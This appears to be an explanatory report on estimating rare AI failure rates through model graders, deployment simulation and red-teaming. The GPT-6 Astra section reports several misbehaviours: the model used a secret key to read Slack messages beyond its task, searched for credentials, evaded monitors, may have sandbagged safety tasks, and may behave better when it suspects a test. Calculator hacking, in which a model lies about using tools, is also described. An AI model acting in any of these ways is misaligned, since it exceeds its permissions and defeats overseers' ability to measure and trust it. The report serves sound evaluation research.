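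A company that compares an old model with a new one runs the same risk. If the grader in the example raises half as many false alarms because the new model writes in a different style, the raw rate falls by 46% even though the new model is no safer. The company could not tell from Fiedler's quality score that its raw rate is unreliable, because the grader gets a high score of 0.899. The score is useful for common outcomes, but for rare ones the company has to compare the false-alarm rate with the failure rate.

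*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, using human labels to rule out implausible error rates. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates more stable. It reduced the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when the method also grouped outputs by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but they are far too small to solve the problem of rare failures.

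### How often model judges make mistakes

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A model judge checked the agent's conversations for mistakes, and people read the full transcripts to find what it had missed. In one batch, the judge's pass-or-fail verdict caught two of nine recurring patterns of defects. In another batch of 100 conversations, the judge gave no failing verdicts, although people confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the verdict caught about 18% of the patterns across batches.

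The judge's notes described problems that its verdicts did not reflect. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the customer's cart or with confirming an order, but the scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The notes did not affect the verdicts, because the software failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A more capable model would probably have made little difference, so a company should measure the sensitivity of its whole grading system and not only of the model inside it.

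Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction is useless when the judge reports no failures. With a raw rate of zero, the correction's numerator is specificity − 1, so the corrected rate is zero or negative regardless of the judge's sensitivity. They conclude that a judge's report of zero failures can't be used to bound the true rate without human data.

Human data on the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, would be enough to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the judge flags nothing in n independent outputs, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/n on the rate of failures it can detect, and dividing that by its sensitivity gives a bound for all failures. With no flags in a million outputs, the bound would be 1 in 333,000 for a perfect judge, but 1 in 67,000 for a judge that catches one failure in five. In the batch of 100 conversations, the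 judge missed all 23 known defects. Its sensitivity could have been zero, so its clean report placed no limit on the true rate.

The 18% figure doesn't transfer directly to other chatbots. The conversations were generated for testing and contained an unusually large share of problems that develop over several messages, the kind the judge was worst at catching. The figure also counts patterns instead of individual failures, and nobody measured the judge's specificity.

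Other judges instead flag acceptable outputs as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 outputs that a model judge had flagged as harmful in adversarial tests and confirmed only 1,437 (22%). They did not review unflagged outputs, so the number of harmful outputs the judge missed is unknown. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the counselling replies that experts considered harmful, but its overall agreement with them was only fair after correcting for chance, which suggests that it also flagged many acceptable replies.

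A grader's errors may balance in a test but not in production. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared a model judge's ratings with those of clinicians. The judge understated the potential for harm in 4.5% of comparisons and overstated it in 3.9%, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. In ordinary traffic, where almost every conversation is acceptable, the judge would have far more opportunities to overstate harm than to understate it.

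A grader's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A company that tests its grader on violent content therefore can't assume it works equally well on investment advice.

### When experts disagree about what counts as a failure

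Sensitivity and specificity are defined only if each output has a correct label. In OpenAI's October 2025 review of answers about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each labelled 30% of answers undesirable at random, they would still agree on 58% of them.

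Two clinicians who agree on 74% of answers could report the same failure rate if their disagreements go equally in both directions, or rates 26 percentage points apart if one is always stricter. OpenAI used difficult conversations, so disagreement is probably less common in ordinary traffic. But when failures are rare, even a few disputed answers can outnumber the clear failures.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that experts can differ consistently in strictness. Three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health prompts. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

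In interviews, the psychiatrists gave different clinical priorities as reasons for their ratings, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the ratings produces a compromise that hides these differences. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more stable but would not settle which priority is right.

A company can instead publish a rate for each definition of harmful. Suppose three reviewers read the 1,090 flagged outputs. All three call 50 of them harmful, at least two call 90 harmful, and at least one calls 240 harmful. Before any correction for missed failures, the rate is 1 in 20,000 if all three reviewers must agree and about 1 in 4,200 if one is enough. If a company calls the failure rare and a critic calls it common, readers can see whether the two disagree about the chatbot's behaviour or about the definition.

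The company also needs a rule for outputs that reviewers can't classify. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a study of security flaws in software that connects AI models to outside tools, counted undecidable flags as false alarms to avoid exaggerating the problem. A company claiming that harm is rare should instead count doubtful cases as failures, to avoid understating the rate.

### Checking the grader

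OpenAI says that setting a grader's threshold involves a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (another name for sensitivity). OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

In the example with a million outputs, precision is 8%. A higher threshold might reduce sensitivity to 60% and raise specificity to 99.99%. The grader would then flag about 160 outputs, 60 of them real failures, and the raw rate would fall by 85%. If people can read every flagged output, the company should choose the lower threshold, because reviewers will discard the false alarms but will never see the failures the grader missed.

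Human reviewers make mistakes too. On one Pinterest policy, Dobi and colleagues found that a model's false-alarm rate was 2.7 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer. The reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of acceptable items. A reviewer with that error rate would confirm about 27 of the 1,000 false alarms in the example, raising the count from 90 to 117. The number could be higher, since Dobi and colleagues found that false alarms are usually borderline cases. A majority vote of three reviewers reduced the false-alarm rate by 1.9 points.

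The company can measure the grader's sensitivity by planting known failures, unmarked, among ordinary outputs. If the grader catches 90 of 100 planted failures, its sensitivity is probably between 82% and 95%. The 90 confirmed failures among the ordinary outputs would then imply a total of roughly 95 to 109. This range doesn't allow for chance variation in the number of confirmed failures.

That estimate is accurate only if the planted examples are as easy to catch as the real failures. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures that are visible in a single message but only 20% of those that develop over a conversation. If the company plants only single-message failures and half of the real ones develop over a conversation, the grader's true sensitivity is 55%. The 90 confirmed failures then imply about 164 in total, not 100.

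Failures that someone found without the grader are a useful check on the planted ones, although those that users report may be unusually obvious. The company can also ask two people to search the same transcripts independently. When Zhang and colleagues did this with 80 conversations, one person flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common. The second person flagged only about half of the conversations that the first did, which suggests that even careful human review can miss many defects.

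As with two-stage sampling, a small random sample of unflagged outputs provides little information about rare failures. *Same Name, Different Server* checked 294 flagged findings and 120 unflagged files, in shuffled order to keep the reviewer's standards from drifting. Samples of this size are reasonable for common flaws, but if 120 outputs sampled from the million were all acceptable, there could still be about 25,000 missed failures.

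The company has to repeat these checks when it changes the grader. On the same Pinterest policy, the shares of violations caught by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 differed by 18 percentage points. A company that switches graders should regrade a stored sample of old outputs with the new grader before reporting that failures have become more or less common.

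## Can failure rates be forecast before release and checked afterwards?

A sampling audit can measure a failure rate only after users have encountered the failures. OpenAI has tried to estimate the rate before release with deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model writes new answers to real past conversations. Williams and colleagues used traffic from four models in the GPT-5 series to forecast failure rates for three of them, then compared the forecasts with the rates observed after release.

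### How the simulation works

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Fix the instructions for a model grader in each category and run it on the new answers. The share that fails is the forecast.
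5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

Developers more often test a new model on difficult prompts, such as real prompts that OpenAI collects because earlier models failed them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy on 21% of the difficult prompts in that category, but in 0.06% of answers in ordinary traffic. Difficult prompts can also miss a problem entirely. GPT-5.4 never failed those about non-violent crime, but it went on to help with such crimes in about one in 8,800 answers.

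The study covered 20 categories of failure in about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Eleven categories were content that OpenAI's policies forbid, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use, because the sample left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's API, users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

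Only the last answer in each conversation comes from the new model. The user's earlier messages were replies to the old model, so the simulation can't show how the conversation would have developed with the new one. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. That is reassuring for failures within one answer, but less so for delusions that a chatbot encourages over weeks.

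### Forecast and measured rates for GPT-5.4

The table shows ten of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.2, the previous model | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
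| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

These are absolute failure rates, which OpenAI's October 2025 report on distressed users did not give. Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide appeared in about one answer in 27,000, and harassment in one in 1,600. The harassment category covers abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at a person or group, so Gemini's "please die" reply would probably have counted. But the category presumably also includes insults that users asked the model to write, so the rate of unprovoked abuse could be far lower.

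Rates for the rarest categories are based on few failures. A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 in 700,000 answers is about 26 failures, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000 before allowing for grader error. The previous model's rate falls inside that interval, so the apparent improvement on self-harm may be due to chance.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across the three releases, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

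The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because fabricated facts are nearly 90 times as common as self-harm failures and any method that gets this broad ordering right will score well. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that each of GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. A constant bias also does not lower the correlation, so forecasts that were all five times too low could still score 1.

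The simulation did better at predicting which way a rate would move. In 13 cases, a category of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, and OpenAI's difficult prompts could also be used to predict the direction. The simulation was right in 12 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, in which neither model failed any of the prompts about extremism. The sample is small, and the 95% intervals overlap, at about 64% to nearly 100% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for the difficult prompts. Still, the simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was.

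Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates would. It didn't. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, K is the number of failures and N is the number of answers. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

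This average mostly reflects common failures. The simulation's 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts raised its average score more than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were nine times as common. A company worried about a rare but serious failure would learn little from the average.

The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true rate barely changes. The split shows where the method does better, but a company doesn't know before release which rates will change.

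A company that published such forecasts as evidence of safety would also have understated the problem more often than not. Among the 11 categories of forbidden content, the forecast was too low in eight, too high in two and correct to one decimal place in one.

### What OpenAI published before release

The forecasts in the table are not the ones OpenAI published with the model. In the March 2026 system card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's answers would not break the harassment policy, which implies 46.6 failures per 100,000 answers. OpenAI expected the real failure rates to be lower than estimated, because the simulation left out the filters that can catch a bad answer after the model writes it.

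The rates that Williams and colleagues later reported were higher than the estimates in 10 of the 11 categories. The rate was 63.4 per 100,000 for harassment and 110.2 for sexual content, which had been estimated at 47.1. Changes in how OpenAI measured the failures may explain some of the difference. For example, GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content was 59.5 in the system card but 88.7 in the later paper.

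Even so, OpenAI stated a numerical rate for a named model before release and later published a figure for comparison. Outsiders can therefore see that the estimate for sexual content was less than half the later rate, a comparison they couldn't make with a description like "very uncommon".

### The preregistration and its corrections

Researchers preregister a study by recording their predictions and statistical tests before seeing them applied to the data, so that they can't adjust either to fit the results. Williams and colleagues filed their preregistration on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They chose to measure traffic from the second and third weeks after release.

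On April 20, after that period had ended, the team filed new forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulation, keeping the same categories, hypotheses and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the new forecasts were made blind, though not entirely before release. In its summary for general readers, OpenAI says only that the GPT-5.4 predictions were preregistered.

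After looking at the outcomes, the team found two errors that had favoured the simulation. A programming error had made the difficult prompts look less accurate than they were, and a copying error had given GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

The table shows the number of categories in which the simulation scored better, based on Williams and colleagues' figures for each stage. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

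| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The only forecasts OpenAI made wholly before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The final advantage over the difficult prompts is just inside the usual 5% significance threshold, but Williams and colleagues say nobody should treat it as confirmed, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts for the two earlier models, which account for 40 of the 60 comparisons behind the 0.91 correlation, were retrospective.

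To the team's credit, readers can learn all this from the registered versions. An outsider with only the final numbers could not have known that two mistakes had made the method look better than it was.

### Why calculator hacking went wrong

Calculator hacking is a failure in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, and their automated search found the behaviour, so the method could have warned OpenAI in advance.

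For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000. The rate actually rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

To find the cause, the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and compared the results with its actual behavior in those weeks. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any difference had to come mainly from the artificial setting, such as tools that behaved differently. To isolate the effect of changes in what users asked, they then compared GPT-5.4's simulated answers to old and new conversations. The setting accounted for most of the largest errors. If the setting had been perfectly realistic, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

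Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the error was software that generated answers differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. Fixing such problems is probably easier than predicting how users will change. But this fix came only after the forecast had proved wrong, and a new tool could introduce another mismatch.

A company can run part of this check before release by simulating the old model, whose real rates it already knows. For GPT-5.2, the simulation gave 37.6 harassment failures per 100,000, when the real rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. The same adjustment would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, so this check is better for spotting unreliable forecasts than for correcting them automatically.

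### Failures that nobody has thought to define

A grader can count only the failures that someone has described to it. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intends. They found none, which rules out only kinds common enough that the search would almost certainly have found them.

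They assumed that the search notices every new type that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new types. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, each type can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

P(fewer than 10 sightings) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

In a Poisson distribution, the probability of nine or fewer sightings falls to 0.005 when the expected number is about 20. With 700,000 answers, the threshold is therefore

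20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000

A new type of failure just below that rate could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion answers. If the same sample contained no cases of one failure defined in advance, the rule of three would give an upper bound on that failure's rate of about 1 in 233,000, nearly seven times lower.

Allowing for 100 new types instead of ten would raise the threshold only to about 1 in 30,000. The threshold depends much more on how many examples the search needs to detect a type. If it reliably detected only types that appeared 100 times, the threshold would be about 1 in 5,500. The evidence that the search works is that it retrospectively found calculator hacking, the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the three releases. That is little evidence that it would detect something subtle after ten examples among 700,000.

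OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, even in a known category. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one. They suggest sampling the riskier conversations more heavily, as in two-stage sampling. This would not help if the failure depended on a new feature, since old conversations contain no requests to use it.

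### Repeating the forecasts with public conversations

Outside researchers can follow the same steps if suitable conversations are public. WildChat is a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, when researchers gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their transcripts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of these chats. The resulting failure rates differed from those in real traffic by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data.

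That is surprisingly good for conversations at least two years old. The WildChat rates also correctly predicted which of two models was better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the errors were much larger than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a longer account that added two older models, found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 110,000. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tool use or long tasks, and WildChat contains little of either. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

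Some failures are also harder for outside researchers to detect. OpenAI's graders could read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before answering, but researchers at other companies usually can't. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because the grader has to know what the model was unsure about to spot this.

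Only OpenAI could measure these errors, because only it had the real rates. WildChat came from users of ChatGPT's underlying models, and it may predict failures less well for other companies' products. An outsider who applied the 2.44-fold figure to Gemini or Claude would be assuming that it holds for them too.

### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

In September 2026, OpenAI used deployment simulation in a public claim that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra had received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the counts.

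OpenAI's staff had originally given the tasks to Codex, the company's programming agent. Each model continued the same 54,218 tasks from the same point. An unreleased model acting on live systems could have caused the harm the test was meant to predict, so another model simulated the responses of files, websites and other tools. The simulating model could also run code in a reconstructed copy of the original workspace.

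A monitor then rated each result for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
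|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 | 34 | 73 |
| Rate | 0.063% (1 in 1,600) | 0.135% (1 in 740) |
| 95% interval for the rate | 0.043% to 0.088% | 0.106% to 0.169% |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 13.6% | 19.5% |
| Tasks where the model voiced suspicion of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Astra had 53% fewer level 3 flags. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 70% for the reduction. Because both models did the same tasks, the proper interval may be narrower, but calculating it requires the number of tasks that produced a flag for both. Either way, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

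Neither model received a level 4 flag. With 54,218 tasks, the upper bound on the rate of level 4 cases is about 1 in 18,000, if the monitor would recognise one. Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials, so at least one behaviour got worse, which the totals don't show.

OpenAI presents these results as an extra signal about use inside the company and says they don't directly measure safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ. The shorter overview does not include that qualification beside the "half as many" claim.

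### What if the model recognises the test?

A measured failure rate can be too low if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Reducing this suspicion, known as evaluation awareness, was one reason for using real conversations, and the approach seems to work with ordinary chats. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, the model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests.

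The coding simulation was less convincing. Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. The news site Transformer argued that the true figure may be higher, because Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models. In Apollo Research's separate tests, which used six artificial scenarios, Astra voiced suspicion in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

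OpenAI responded by removing every task in which either model's output had expressed suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags in the remaining tasks. The company also put more weight on a different check, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to distinguish Astra's simulated work from the original. Sol mistook the simulation for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

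This answers the objection only for suspicion that Astra expressed in words. The second check has a similar gap, since it shows what Sol could detect, and Astra, the more capable model, might detect more.

The amount of unspoken suspicion needed to explain the result depends on how risky opportunities were spread across the tasks. If they were spread evenly, Astra would have to recognise more than half of the tasks as tests and behave perfectly in each one, which seems unlikely given the other evidence. But a task that offers an unguarded password may look both more tempting and more like a test than a routine bug fix. The models differ by only 39 flags, so if Astra held back in 39 such tasks, fewer than one in a thousand, because it suspected a test, that would explain the whole difference.

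Suspicion that the environment is simulated could also raise a model's failure rate, because the model may treat breaking a rule as harmless. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in tests where Astra attacked outside targets, the model often considered whether its environment was simulated. The institute could not yet say how this had affected Astra's actions. It added that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before acting on them.

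The monitor may also have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, because it relied on the models' written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true reduction would be about 30% instead of 53%. If its catch rate for Astra were less than half its rate for Sol, Astra would seriously misbehave more often than Sol. OpenAI counters that many highly destructive actions are obvious from what the model does, whatever it writes beforehand. That is plausible for deleting data, but less so for misreporting results or quietly doing poor work. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was doing the latter on safety tasks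 it didn't like.

OpenAI monitors all of Astra's internal use of tools, so it could apply the same severity scale to comparable real tasks and publish the rates of misbehaviour for both simulated and real work. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a simulation, the rate should be higher in real work. The comparison would not reveal misbehaviour that the monitor misses in both settings. Finding that would require different evidence, such as people checking a random sample of the finished work.

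## What can red-teaming say about frequency?

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail, whereas deployment simulation starts from conversations that users really had. Red-teaming is a good way to prove that a failure is possible, but the share of attempts that succeed does not measure how often users' messages lead to failures.

### What a success rate depends on

If 50 of a red team's 1,000 attempts succeed, its success rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 6.5%. The interval describes what would happen if similar testers repeated the exercise with new prompts chosen in the same way. It doesn't cover ordinary use, because the testers didn't draw their prompts from it. GPT-5.4's failure rate for harassment, for instance, was about 350 times higher on OpenAI's difficult prompts than in ordinary traffic. The same limit applies to the success rates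 that campaign groups publish for prompts they wrote themselves.

Even two red-team rates may not be comparable with each other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier paper in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method could pick the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the second got only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the extra attempts could explain much of the gap.

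The effect of extra attempts depends on how failures are spread across requests. Suppose two chatbots both fail in 1% of attempts. One always fails on the same 1% of requests and never on the rest, so testers who get 50 attempts per request still succeed on only 1% of requests. The other has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request, so 50 attempts let testers succeed on about 40% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two small models. When they made the models' outputs more random, the success rate per attempt mostly stayed near 20%, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose.

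Red-teaming results also depend on the choice of requests. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a chatbot can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. The set also included ten requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly wouldn't, and that the other seven were borderline.

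### Adding adversarial traffic to an overall rate

A red-team rate can enter an overall failure rate if the company knows what share of its traffic is adversarial, meaning that the user is trying to make the system fail:

overall rate = adversarial share × adversarial failure rate + ordinary share × ordinary failure rate

If 0.1% of messages are adversarial and 5% of those produce the harmful output, while 0.001% of the remaining messages do, the overall rate is 0.005% + 0.001%, or about 0.006%. Adversarial messages cause five-sixths of the harmful outputs in this example, so the overall rate depends heavily on what share of messages are adversarial.

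| Adversarial share of traffic | Overall failure rate | Share of failures that are adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0015% (1 in 67,000) | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% (1 in 17,000) | 83% |
| 1% | 0.051% (1 in 2,000) | 98% |

The company has to measure the adversarial share of its traffic by grading a random sample. If graders find ten adversarial messages in 10,000, the 95% interval for the share is about 0.05% to 0.18%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.010%, even if the 5% is exactly right.

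The 5% is probably harder to defend. Most people who try to break a chatbot are less skilled than a professional red team, but they can copy a prompt that worked for someone else and use it as often as they like. When such a prompt spreads online, both the adversarial share and its failure rate can rise within a day, even though the model hasn't changed. A company that can read its own logs would do better to measure failures in real adversarial messages and keep the red team's rate as a rough check.

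A developer should publish the rate of harmful outputs under adversarial prompting separately from the rate in ordinary use. A student who wants homework help needs to know the ordinary rate. For instructions that could help someone build a weapon, the adversarial rate matters more, because the person who provokes the failure may also cause the harm.

### How much effort a failure takes

Red-teaming is better suited to measuring how hard a failure is to produce. In a recent example, Chouldechova and colleagues tried the 160 requests on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small, older model. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 31% with one attempt at each request. With 50 attempts at each, Chouldechova and colleagues got at least one success on 83% of the requests. They also used a different judge and a more random setting, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole increase. Some of the requests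 were harmless, so some of the successes were harmless too.

For the remaining 17%, or about 27 requests, all 50 attempts failed. By the rule of three, any one of these requests could still have a success rate of up to 6% per attempt.

In human red-teaming, it is often better to count testers than attempts, because one person's attempts build on each other. If 40 people work separately for ten hours each and none produces a particular failure, the upper bound on the chance that another such person would produce it in ten hours is about 7%. Testers who share ideas provide less information than the same number working alone, just as many messages from one user provide less than the same number from different users.

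A company could use this result to argue that a casual user is unlikely to break the system, but not that nobody will. One success is enough to produce a screenshot of the harmful output, and if 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is more than 99%.

### The chance of finding a new kind of failure

Testers can also estimate how likely they are to find something new if they continue. They sort the failures they have found into types and count the types that appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

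chance that the next test reveals a new type ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of tests. If 12 types each appeared once in 5,000 tests, the estimate is 12/5,000, or 0.24%.

This works because any of the 5,000 tests could equally have come last. A test picked at random to be last would have revealed a new type only if no other test had shown that type, which is true of 12 of the 5,000. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

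The 0.24% estimates how often testing discovers a new type of failure, not how often the model fails in use. A type that testers have already seen 500 times adds nothing to it. The estimate is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general error bound that holds however common or rare the types are. For 5,000 tests, the bound guarantees only that the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to 0.24 points would take about 4.5 million tests. The error is usually much smaller than this worst case, and treating the 12 as a Poisson count gives a rough range of 0.12% to 0.42%.

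In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find bugs in other software. Ecologists had long used such methods to estimate how many insect species a survey had missed, and Böhme treated each kind of program behaviour as a species. Until then, testers had little basis for deciding when to stop. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company's researchers decided mostly from experience.

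Böhme focused on residual risk, the chance that the next test exposes an error when no test has done so yet. A first error would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of seeing any new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance of an error. This bound is less useful for chatbots, since someone would have to decide when two harmless answers count as the same behaviour. The rule of three doesn't require that decision, and it gives a bound of 0.06% if 5,000 independent tests find no errors.

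The species methods are more useful once a red team has found some failures and wants to know whether to continue. The number of types still undiscovered is roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If 12 types appeared once and six appeared twice, about 12 remain undiscovered. By Böhme's formulas, another 5,000 tests should reveal seven or eight of them, after which each further test would have about a 0.09% chance of revealing a new type. In software testing, such estimates of the total number of types tend to be too low.

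### When testers change strategy

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every test comes from the same procedure, but human testers change their approach when it stops working or they notice something promising. Suppose the first 4,000 of the 5,000 tests used one approach and produced two of the 12 types seen only once, while the last 1,000 used a new approach and produced the other ten. The pooled estimate is still 0.24%, but the chance that the next test with the new approach reveals a new type is about 1%.

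Testers normally try to reproduce a new failure, which is good practice but can also bias the estimate. If they succeed every time and log the repeats as further tests, no type of failure appears only once, and the estimated chance of finding a new type falls to zero. They should leave these repeats out of the count.

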